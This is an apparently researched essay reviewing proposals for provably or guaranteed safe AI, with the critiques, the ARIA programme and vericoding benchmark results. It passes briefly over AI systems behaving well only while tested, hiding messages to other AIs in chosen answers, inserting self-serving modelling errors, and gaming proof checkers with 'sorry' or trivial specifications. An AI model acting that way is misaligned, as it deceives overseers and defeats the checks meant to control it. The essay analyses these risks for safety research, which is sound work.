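The claim that evidence can be faked is most convincing when the evidence comes from the AI itself, because a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Other evidence is harder to fake. For example, no AI could have tampered with the failed attacks on ciphers in the 1990s. But the December findings show that genuine evidence like this can still mislead people.

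People also need ordinary evidence to learn that a proof is valid. Somebody has to read the checker's result and trust that the machine ran the right program. An adversary who could fake any evidence could fake a "proof accepted" message. Tegmark and Omohundro want tamper detection and several independent sensors to prevent this, and they hope for "extremely high confidence" in the readings. This is sensible, but it means that their own system has to accept some evidence short of proof.

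Tegmark and Omohundro support the abstract argument with examples of current failures. AI companies train their models on human judgements of their answers. Tegmark and Omohundro quote a 2023 paper by Wolf and colleagues, which concludes that any such process that weakens bad behaviour without removing it leaves a model open to hostile prompts. Careful companies can also lose control of their models. After Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, somebody leaked its weights within a week. An anonymous hacker altered another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity.

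These cases are good evidence that training alone is not enough and that somebody will give AI hostile instructions. They don't rule out every safeguard other than proof. For instance, the expiring tokens that Tegmark and Omohundro borrowed from Aguirre could stop a chip even if nobody had proved anything about the neural network running on it.

The abstract of the 2023 paper calls provable safety the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. If a guarantee means mathematical certainty, this is almost true by definition, because only proofs provide that certainty. The title leaves out the guarantee and implies that nobody can control AGI at all without proof, a much stronger claim that the paper's argument does not establish. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one that people are extremely confident is safe, and they accept that infrastructure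 could in theory be safe without anyone writing down the proofs.

People control aircraft and nuclear reactors without mathematical certainty. Tegmark and Omohundro would rightly object that a reactor does not search for ways to defeat its operators. This is a strong reason to demand far better evidence of safety for a superintelligence than for a reactor, but deciding how much better means estimating probabilities. Tegmark and Omohundro say that anyone who proposes a different approach should explain in detail how it guarantees success. Their own approach cannot meet that standard until somebody writes a specification covering everything people need to be safe from.

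### Is such a proof impossible?

Other critics argue that nobody will ever be able to guarantee control, with or without proof. One of their arguments starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Suppose there were a perfect safety checker that could determine whether any given program would ever cause harm. Take any program P that cannot hurt anyone itself, and put it inside a new program:

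```
run P
harm humans
```

The new program does harm only if P stops, so the safety checker would reveal whether P stops. Because P could be any harmless program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A perfect safety checker therefore cannot exist. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence is general enough to run any program and that the world could present it with any input, as Haider explains in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*. Its behaviour would then be at least as hard to predict as that of an arbitrary program.

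The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The impossibility result concerns a single procedure that works for all programs, but engineers need to know about particular programs. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Engineers can write programs so that they are easy to verify, as the seL4 team did. CSER adds that people could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, but concedes that complex systems may remain unpredictable in practice.

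This reply succeeds, and Tegmark and Omohundro's design strengthens it. Their hardware only has to reject programs that come without a valid proof, so it doesn't have to determine whether every program is safe. The same rule covers an AI that writes new code while it is running, because each new piece of code would need its own proof. The drawback is that people can't use safe programs whose proofs nobody can find.

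The halting problem also concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. For a real computer, exhaustive checking would eventually settle whether a program stops, for the same reason it would settle whether the traffic lights can both turn green. This helps neither side much in practice, because the check would take far too long for any large system.

A newer result is closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's hopes. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI, given strict definitions of all three. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem a human can provably solve.

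In the simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, an AI called A examines programs and reports whether they always stop. They construct a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A reports that the program always stops, the program runs forever. If A gives any other answer, the program stops at once. A safe system cannot report that the program always stops, because that would make the report false. A must therefore give another answer, so the program always stops. A person who trusts A can follow this reasoning to prove that the program always stops, but A can never report it. Because a human can solve a problem that A cannot, A is not an AGI by their definition.

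The proof is sound, but the missing ability is very narrow. An AI that declined to answer one puzzle built around its own answers could still design drugs, write software or outwit its overseers. People have the same limitation, since Anna cannot truthfully assert "Anna will never assert this sentence", although everyone else can. Panigrahy and Sharan note that their result may not hold under looser definitions of safety and trust. Their definition of safety also concerns false claims, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want to prevent harmful actions.

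Haider adds an argument from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good therefore could not establish that a more powerful successor's reasoning is sound, even if the successor reasons by the same rules. This is a serious obstacle if the AI has to trust its successor's judgement. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, however, a fixed checker would examine each proof the successor submits, so nobody would need to trust the successor in general. People would still have to trust the checker's axioms. If those axioms are consistent and strong enough for this work, they cannot be used to prove their own consistency.

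Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI will do and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. These are separate abilities, and a guarantee requires only the second. For example, a person can prove that a chess program will always make legal moves without being able to predict any of them.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws the broadest conclusion. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that the control problem has no solution and that people can hope only for "safer AI", not AI that is 100% safe. He accepts that engineers can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. His argument is about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he complains that researchers are trying to control such a system without first showing that control is possible.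 The complaint is fair, but the lack of such a proof doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy also quotes a warning from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an impossibility claim covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

Ben Goertzel, who leads the OpenCog project to build AGI, has more practical doubts. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he argued that high intelligence on realistic amounts of computing power probably requires some fundamental unpredictability. He had sketched a design that he thought might be provably safe, but building it would have taken far too much computing power. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) concluded that nobody could guarantee that an AGI would be friendly to humans. They expected a proof to require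 dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics, a formal definition of friendliness and a formal description of the physical environment. AI may be able to supply the mathematics, since it is already producing new results, but the other two requirements are as hard to meet as they were in 2012. Goertzel and Pitt recommended improving the odds instead, for example by giving AI systems a rich ethical education.

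### Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for proof

In his 2010 essay, Goertzel wrote that the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, believed that building AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares still expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present knowledge, but they do not ask for a proof of safety. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because the people writing the proof may be wrong about how the physical world works. They also doubt that such a proof would be worth the effort even if it were possible.

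Yudkowsky and Soares approve of society taking justified risks. They object to superintelligence because the danger is extreme, and they compare humanity to passengers in a car heading for a cliff, who should stop whatever the condition of their seat belts. On this view, researchers need to understand AI far better than they do today, but they don't need certainty. Yampolskiy disagrees because he thinks partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake.

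If only a proof is good enough and no proof is possible, then people should not build superintelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule would also prevent superintelligence if nobody finds the proofs, because it would forbid powerful hardware from running anything without one.

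## Can a proof guarantee safety in the physical world?

Engineers can prove a drone's flight program correct and still lose the drone to a strong gust or a cracked propeller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper led by David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, tries to deal with this by including a mathematical description of the drone's surroundings in the proof. Their fifteen co-authors included Tegmark, Omohundro and two of the best-known researchers in AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

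### What guaranteed safe AI would guarantee

The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes, and outsiders can audit this proof. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where possible.

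Suppose the delivery drone with a height limit of 120 metres has a flight program that aims for 110 metres, and the world model allows the altimeter to be wrong by up to 2 metres and a gust to lift the drone by up to 5. The drone then never rises above 117 metres, so the verifier can prove that it obeys the limit without anyone having to predict the wind. Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, calls this a sound overapproximation in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model must cover every wind the drone meets, but it may also cover winds that never occur. If a real gust lifts the drone by 15 metres, the drone can reach 127 metres and break the limit. This can happen even though the proof contains no mistake, because the model assumed weaker gusts.

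Instead of proving that the drone will never break the limit, the verifier might prove the weaker claim that it does so on at most one flight in 100,000. A still weaker guarantee comes from a calculation that would give a correct upper bound on the risk if it ran for long enough. Engineers who stop it early have only an estimate, which may be too low if the calculation has not yet accounted for some rare kind of accident.

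All these guarantees depend on the world model. Let ε be the proven upper limit on the probability of harm when the model holds, and δ the probability that it doesn't hold. Harm must occur either while the model holds or while it fails, so

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

Engineers might prove that ε, the risk of failure if their model is right, is one in a billion. But if δ, the chance that the model has left out something important, is one in a thousand, they can only promise a total risk of about one in a thousand. Better proofs reduce ε but not δ, which people have to estimate from experience. Most of the dispute over guaranteed safe AI is about how small δ can get.

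This position is more modest than Tegmark and Omohundro's in 2023, when they called proof the only path to controllable AGI. The 2024 paper accepts limits on probability where certainty is impossible. It also concedes that researchers might instead get comparable guarantees by extracting readable decision rules from a trained network. But it still argues that its approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate.

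Its argument against relying on tests is partly statistical. In one of its examples, a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, so it probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even this overstates what the test shows, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. Being 95% confident that a car fails less often than that takes about three million failure-free miles. The result also holds only while road conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars. World models depend on stable conditions too, because engineers learn how far a gust can lift a drone by measuring gusts.

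### A verified computer on the way to Mars

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of both papers. Ammann considers it one of the two most substantive critiques she knows of. Dickson predicted that nobody would obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and that people would at best get guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.

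Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had verified that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. They had proved nothing about the descent itself, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. According to the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software verification would therefore have cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Dickson also points out that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it will not crash, despite the money companies have spent on making them safe.

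Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. She would add a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious mode when they don't match. She also describes a design with two controllers, one advanced and one simple. Before each move by the advanced controller, the system checks whether the simple one could still restore safety afterwards. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately. The verifier then only has to check a couple of steps ahead, which makes Dickson's complaint about short periods much weaker.

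Returning to a safe state suits a drone, which can usually land. It would help much less with a lander halfway through its descent, which has no such state, or with a chatbot that has already given somebody a dangerous recipe.

In a more ambitious reply to Dickson, Omohundro argued that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything in ordinary experience, made up of general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics. Engineers' models of fluids, steel and circuits have their own formal rules, which experiments and theory connect to that foundation. A reader objected that nobody could work out from the fundamental equations alone how water freezes under pressure. In practice, scientists measure what water does and then look for approximations that fit.

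Even if Omohundro is right about the physics, the reader's point matters more for safety, because a complete set of laws is no use to a verifier that can't calculate with them. Engineers learn the strength of a steel beam by breaking similar beams and then allow a generous margin. This works very well, but no theorem can remove the δ that remains. Omohundro pointed out that an attacker could tamper with the manufacture of the beams so that the engineer's formulas no longer apply. He wants formal models to include such weaknesses in their own assumptions.

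He also reminded Dickson that the plan is to design systems so that people can verify them. Chip makers already do something similar when they follow design rules that keep circuits within well-understood limits. This is a good answer for a chip or a drone, but it doesn't apply to the human body, which people can't redesign to make it verifiable.

### Proving that DNA is harmless

Dickson also predicted that proof would fail for most of the threats people fear most, because those threats are too complex to model. He argues that to be certain how a new virus would affect someone, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the person's whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

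Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's initial state, and Dickson's third prediction was that this data would not be available. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes and still not show the brain's activity.

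One reader accused Dickson of attacking a stronger claim than anyone had made. The reader thought Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme statements was fairly reasonable, if uncharitable, but that he then treated the 2024 framework as the same proposal. Nobody needs to simulate a body to build a DNA synthesis machine that cannot make certain known pathogens. Omohundro later made the same point, saying that he and Tegmark had never proposed a system that decides by itself which DNA is safe for humans. They had assumed that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would only have to refuse everything else.

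The accusation is partly fair. Checking a list is easy to specify, and Dickson's simulations are irrelevant to it. But he did not invent the harder version, which appears in the 2023 bioterrorism scenario, where a biochemical design system releases a design only with a proof that it is safe for humans. Using a list also leaves the difficult judgement to the board, which would have to approve each new sequence before a laboratory could make it. And somebody could order several permitted fragments and join them by hand into a forbidden sequence, unless the specification also covers what people do with the machine's products.

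Ammann proposes a way to judge new sequences without simulating a body. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect humans, scientists would compare each protein it encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, they would model only a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres and check whether the viral protein could help the virus enter the cell. If no pair allows entry, the virus is harmless to people. Because the rule is cautious, it would also ban some useful gene therapies.

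This scheme is an improvement on simulating 36 trillion cells, and it shows why Dickson was wrong to assume that a safety proof needs a precise forecast. But it still needs a model of protein binding that never misses a dangerous pair, and nobody has one. It also covers only harm from viruses entering human cells, and a toxin gene can be dangerous inside an ordinary bacterium. Ammann accepts that the scheme is too hard for current technology and offers it partly as an illustration.

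She also acknowledges limits to the approach. She thinks it suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as running electricity grids and supply chains, but is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She and Dickson therefore largely agree about his example of a chatbot that comes with a proof that it will never misinform people. She also limits the approach to AI that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by calculation alone. This restriction is important because Tegmark and Omohundro's main worry in 2023 was superintelligence, and a sufficiently advanced one might be able to do that.

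### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 paper. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that about a million developers use, and he strongly supports research on guaranteed safe AI as one approach among several. But in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 essay, he called the paper "uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification and overly dismissive of other approaches".

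In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to convince him that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He is especially doubtful about biology, because people don't know what much of the body's genetic material does. He estimates that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

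Ammann has a reasonable answer to the general point. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where others can check and criticise them, though this makes them no more likely to be true. A company that relies on training and testing also assumes that the world will resemble its tests, but outsiders may never see that assumption.

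Hatfield-Dodds also challenged supporters of the approach to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt is an MIT biologist known for his work on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. The task is difficult because the same techniques can serve both dangerous and valuable projects. Hatfield-Dodds considers safety a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology, so he doubts that specifying the equipment alone could be enough.

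Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but his fourth prediction was that it would give major help with models and specifications only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Experts have already spent millions of hours on models and specifications, and he saw no reason why adding AIs of ordinary human ability should suddenly solve the remaining problems. Ammann expects AI assistants to propose parts of a model and search for surprising counterexamples, much as they already help programmers, while human experts check the result. She does not want to automate the modelling completely, because a misaligned AI could then introduce errors that suit it.

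AI has since advanced faster than supporters of the approach expected. In November 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had predicted. Dickson's timing therefore looks too pessimistic for the parts of the work that resemble programming. More capable AI will not help much with biology and human behaviour until somebody collects the missing measurements.

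### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay raised a more general doubt, based on experience in cryptography. Cryptographers have repeatedly proved schemes secure, then found that the proof contained a mistake or that their definition of "secure" was wrong. They needed decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than the safety of an AI, and they still make such mistakes. The commenter thought an AI would be harder to get right and saw no sign that researchers would have decades to practise.

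For example, researchers had proved that the procedure by which a phone and a Wi-Fi router agree on an encryption key keeps the key secret. In 2017 the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker could replay one message of the procedure and make the phone install the same key again. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat, and the attacker could then decrypt some of the traffic. The key stayed secret, as the researchers had proved, but nobody had thought to require that a device install each key only once.

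The same commenter imagined an AI using a brilliant but false argument to persuade someone living in an impregnable fortress to adopt its goals. It would be odd to call that person secure, even though the walls held. A specification that rules this out has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition that a computer could check.

Even when everything is digital, it is much easier to specify that a program is safe from outside interference than that it won't harm other systems. A reader who supports proof-carrying code explained the difference to Omohundro. To prove that attackers can't make a program misbehave, a programmer needs to describe only that program and the inputs it may receive. But a program may send a series of ordinary requests to somebody else's database and trigger an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, the proof would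 have to cover the code of every machine the program might contact. The reader knew of no verification technique that could do anything like this.

Omohundro said his own aim was to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. If every database had a proof that no sequence of requests could harm it, nobody would need to prove anything about the programs that contact it. That would work for software if people replaced all of it, but it would not work for living things.

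An AI could also hide something harmful in an answer that passes every check. If a task has 1,024 equally acceptable solutions, the choice among them can carry ten bits of hidden information, perhaps to another AI. Ammann suggests asking for a proof that the solution is correct and that it is the only one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries a single bit. Most practical tasks have many good solutions, so engineers would often have to add conditions until only one was left. Where this is too strict, they could instead limit how much information the choice may carry.

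### Why bounds on neural networks become useless

Hatfield-Dodds objects to attempts at proofs about neural networks themselves, arguing that even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro agrees about the networks behind today's language models. Interval arithmetic, a simple way to calculate a range that is certain to contain a program's output, is the easiest way to see why.

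If one number lies between *a* and *b* and another between *c* and *d*, their difference lies between *a* − *d* and *b* − *c*. Commenting under the essay he wrote with Goldhaber, Omohundro showed how this rule can go wrong with the function f(x) = x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but the rule gives an interval from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or [−1, 1]. This interval contains the right answer but is much too wide, because the rule treats the two copies of x as unrelated numbers.

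A verifier can narrow the interval by splitting the input range into pieces. If it handles x from 0 to ½ and then from ½ to 1, it gets [−½, ½] both times, and with a thousand pieces the bounds are within a thousandth of zero. But checking a function with 20 inputs, each split into ten pieces, takes 10²⁰ separate calculations, and language models have far more than 20 inputs.

The excess also grows from one layer of a network to the next. Suppose one layer replaces two numbers, x and y, with their sum and their difference. The next layer takes the sum and difference of those results and halves them, which gives back x and y. If both numbers start between −1 and 1, they also end there. Interval arithmetic puts the first layer's results between −2 and 2. It doesn't track that both results depend on the same x and y, so it also puts the second layer's results between −2 and 2, which is double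 the true limit. After 100 layers alternating in this way, the bound is 2⁵⁰, about a million billion, and the true limit is still 1.

Another commenter expected the same thing to happen with Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion weights, and pointed out that interval bounds already become far too wide for tiny networks on toy problems. Omohundro replied that better methods track how the numbers depend on one another, and that advanced AI provers might find the true bound. The commenter answered that tracking every dependence takes exponential time.

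A better method might also reveal that the true bound is bad. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change the result. On a machine that keeps 16 digits, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. The chips that run language models often add numbers in an unpredictable order. The commenter believed that an adversary who controlled that order could push a large model into dangerous behaviour. If so, the model is unsafe under some orders, and no prover can show that it is safe under all of them. Engineers would have to assume that the rounding errors are random. Assuming exact arithmetic wouldn't help, since, as Hatfield-Dodds notes, the conclusions would then be irrelevant to the real machine.

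Omohundro proposes checking the network's output rather than the network itself, which avoids the problem of bounding a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A gatekeeper, which works like a provable contract, blocks every plan or program that arrives without a proof of safety. The commenter thought that anyone who applied this rule to all potentially dangerous uses would almost certainly be unable to compete with people who didn't. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that ordinary software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

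Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can stay safe by building AI only as a tool that answers questions. Anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by writing a short loop that asks it for the best next action, carries out that action, reports the result and asks again. A gatekeeper would still help, because it checks actions wherever they come from, but only if the person who wrote the loop cannot use equipment that lacks one.

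### When correct software runs on real chips

Rowhammer is an attack on computer memory that exploits the physics of the chip. The chip stores bits as tiny electric charges, arranged in rows, and tops them up many times a second. If a program reads one row rapidly and repeatedly, the electrical disturbance can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a bit changes. The program never writes to those rows, which may belong to another program or to the operating system. According to Omohundro, most memory chips of the usual type are vulnerable, and they become more so as manufacturers pack the rows closer together. Attackers have used the effect to discover cryptographic keys.

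One of Omohundro's basic guardrails is a proof that a program never reads or writes outside its own memory. A Rowhammer program can satisfy this rule. In the mathematical model, memory changes only when a program writes to it, and this program writes only where it is allowed to. The logical design of the chip may also be flawless. The mistake is assuming that reading one row leaves the others unchanged, because in a physical chip, repeatedly reading one row can change the data in nearby rows.

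Omohundro suggests extending the model to the electromagnetism and materials of the chip. Engineers could then work out all the dangerous patterns of memory access and automatically rewrite programs to avoid them. This seems feasible for a known effect like Rowhammer, but it is harder to be confident about effects that nobody has discovered. A superintelligence with access to a chip could experiment on it to find them, and the defenders' model has to be complete before those experiments start.

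Dickson's fifth prediction concerns whether a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Even if a proof about a DNA synthesis machine is flawless, the factory may have made a mistake or built in a back door. Checking for this would require taking the machine apart and comparing every wire and transistor with the design, and an inspector with that much access could also tamper with it. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything. Dickson concluded that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

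Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a particular system. This can show that nobody has altered the certificate and that a device holds the right secret key. She acknowledges that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper sensors, which erase the keys when someone opens the device, would help after the device leaves the factory, but they would not reveal a back door that was there from the beginning. Dickson is therefore right that people would have to inspect at least the factories, and probably a sample of the finished machines.

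### The bet on an unpickable lock

One of the projects Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested in 2024 was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In an ordinary lock, the same parts sense the shape of the key and check whether it is right, so a picker can feel the pins respond. Omohundro would separate the two functions so that the part a picker can reach holds no information about the correct key.

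Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would attempt the lock, or that the attempt would fail in design, fail in manufacture or produce a lock that could be picked. He called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Omohundro declined to bet, explaining that he had said such projects should happen, not that they would. Ben Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

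Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the proof does not cover picking, or if nobody has made at least three consistent copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If a suitable lock exists by the end of 2026, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon, and they may study the design in advance. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock, each man gives half his stake to charity. They chose Raemon, who helps run the forum LessWrong, as arbiter.

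The bettors left the arbiter to decide what counts as picking the lock. One reader had suggested settling this beforehand, because someone might build a device that opens the lock in a way no locksmith has thought of. Another replied that finding a good definition was much of what the bet was meant to test. A third asked about a motorised key that adjusts its own shape and feels the pins with pressure sensors. People did not immediately agree on the specification even for a lock, which is small and has one purpose.

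At these odds, the bet was worthwhile for Goldhaber if he thought he had more than a one in eleven chance of winning, or about 9%. He later told Hatfield-Dodds that his estimate had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical engineering to start within six months, and none had. With less than a month until the first deadline, nobody in the discussion has announced a qualifying lock, and neither man has declared the bet settled.

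If Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of December, it will be weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, because nobody may have tried to build one. It will be better evidence of the obstacles that come before the mathematics, since locksmiths, engineers and verification experts would have to work together on a product that no customer has ordered.

### Britain's programme turns to software

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it, and work began in mid-2024. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) describes the original aim as showing that advanced AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

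The programme has since changed direction twice. It had planned to pay a dedicated team to train AI for the work, but Dalrymple came to expect that ordinary leading models would soon have most of the necessary skills. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, so ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. It moved the team's £18 million, almost a third of the budget, into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

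ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Existing physical projects were allowed to finish. One studies pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

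ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress. The programme had assumed that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, but by 2026 ARIA considered this false. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. This is a significant retreat from the 2023 plan, in which a global standard would prevent powerful hardware from running unproved code.

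Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This is a sensible choice because a firewall handles streams of data, which engineers can describe exactly, and it would protect physical systems without anyone having to model them. It is also close to what Dickson considered realistic. ARIA has not said that physical modelling proved too hard, and its researchers are still working on ways to describe physical systems and neural controllers.

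In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some of the theoretical projects as closed and others as active, and applications were open for teams to build and verify security-critical components. The programme was still offering funding in early December, according to ARIA's *Opportunity seeds*, and is due to end in late 2027. Its 2026 call also invited applications from adversarial evaluation teams, which test verified systems by trying to defeat them. If the proofs are correct, those teams will have to look for attacks that the specification doesn't cover or physical effects that the model omits.

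## Can AI now write software that comes with a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on AI that can write proofs about programs, which no AI did well in 2023. Their evidence that this would soon change came mostly from mathematics. In 2020 an OpenAI model proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems that people had already proved, and in 2022 a system from Meta proved 82.6%. Tegmark and Omohundro thought automated proof was about where several other fields of AI had been in 2014, just before machine learning transformed them. They said people might soon routinely use AI to prove properties of programs "vastly faster and better than is possible today".

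Three years later, this forecast looks right for software whose purpose can be stated precisely. Researchers have made much less progress on turning the knowledge inside a large neural network into verified code.

### Recovering an algorithm from a small network

The addition program in Tegmark's 2023 talk came from a larger project described in *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a paper Tegmark co-wrote. The team trained small recurrent neural networks on 62 simple tasks, including adding binary numbers, keeping a running total and simulating a weight on a spring. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and updates a memory as it goes. For each task, an automated procedure looked for the smallest network that made no mistakes, recorded the states of its memory and tried to turn them into a short Python program.

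In the addition network, 10,000 recorded memory states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, and here one bit was the digit to write down and the other was the carry. The procedure then listed how the bits changed at each step and searched for the shortest formulas that reproduced the list. With clearer variable names, the core of the resulting program is:

```
digit = carry ^ s ^ t
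carry = carry + s + t > 1
```

Here *s* and *t* are the next digits of the two numbers, starting from the right, and the sign ^ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program first combines 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then combines the carry with 1 and 0, writes 0 and carries 1. Finally it writes the carried 1, giving 100, or 4. The network had found this method, which children learn at school, from examples alone.

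The procedure solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which got examples and three chances to find a program, solved 30. The procedure solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so the two were complementary.

The 30 failures matter more for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that the networks learned perfectly, so in all 30 cases the network had the skill but the procedure could not extract it. One of these tasks was as simple as tracking the smallest number so far. Sometimes noise in the network put a few wrong entries in the list of steps, so no neat formula fitted the list. Other networks stored information as continuously varying quantities instead of separate states, which the procedure could not handle. The largest network had a memory of only 81 numbers.

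The proof of the addition program was not automatic either. The researchers translated the Python into Dafny and added the specification and the intermediate claims by hand. Michaud and colleagues write that the proof covers any binary numbers, but the Dafny program they published accepts only ten-bit inputs. A computer could test all 2²⁰ possible pairs, about a million, in seconds, so the published example did not need a proof, though the proof's reasoning would also work for longer numbers.

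### The vericoding benchmark

In 2025 Tegmark and his collaborators tested a more direct route, which they named vericoding. A person supplies a formal specification, and the AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The name plays on vibe coding, in which people describe what they want in plain language and get code that may contain bugs.

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications from existing verification benchmarks, ordinary programming exercises, and the documentation of mathematical libraries such as NumPy. Where a source included a solution, they deleted the program and proof and left gaps for the AI to fill. They also used AI to turn plain descriptions into formal specifications and to translate specifications between Dafny, Lean and Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust. After quality checks, 10,868 tasks remained.

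They tested nine language models without any special training. A model filled in the gaps, and a script looked for cheating before the verifier checked the result. If either found a problem, the model saw the error messages and could try again, usually up to five attempts in total. The script was necessary because Lean has a command, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny can be told to assume something false, from which anything follows. A model could also try to replace the specification with one that is always true.

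| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Rust, with Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The right-hand column, which Tegmark presented in his November 2025 talk, combines the results of nine models. A user could do the same by running all nine and keeping whatever passed, because the verifier identifies a correct proof. On most benchmarks, combining models like this would be misleading, because a user with nine different answers wouldn't know which was right.

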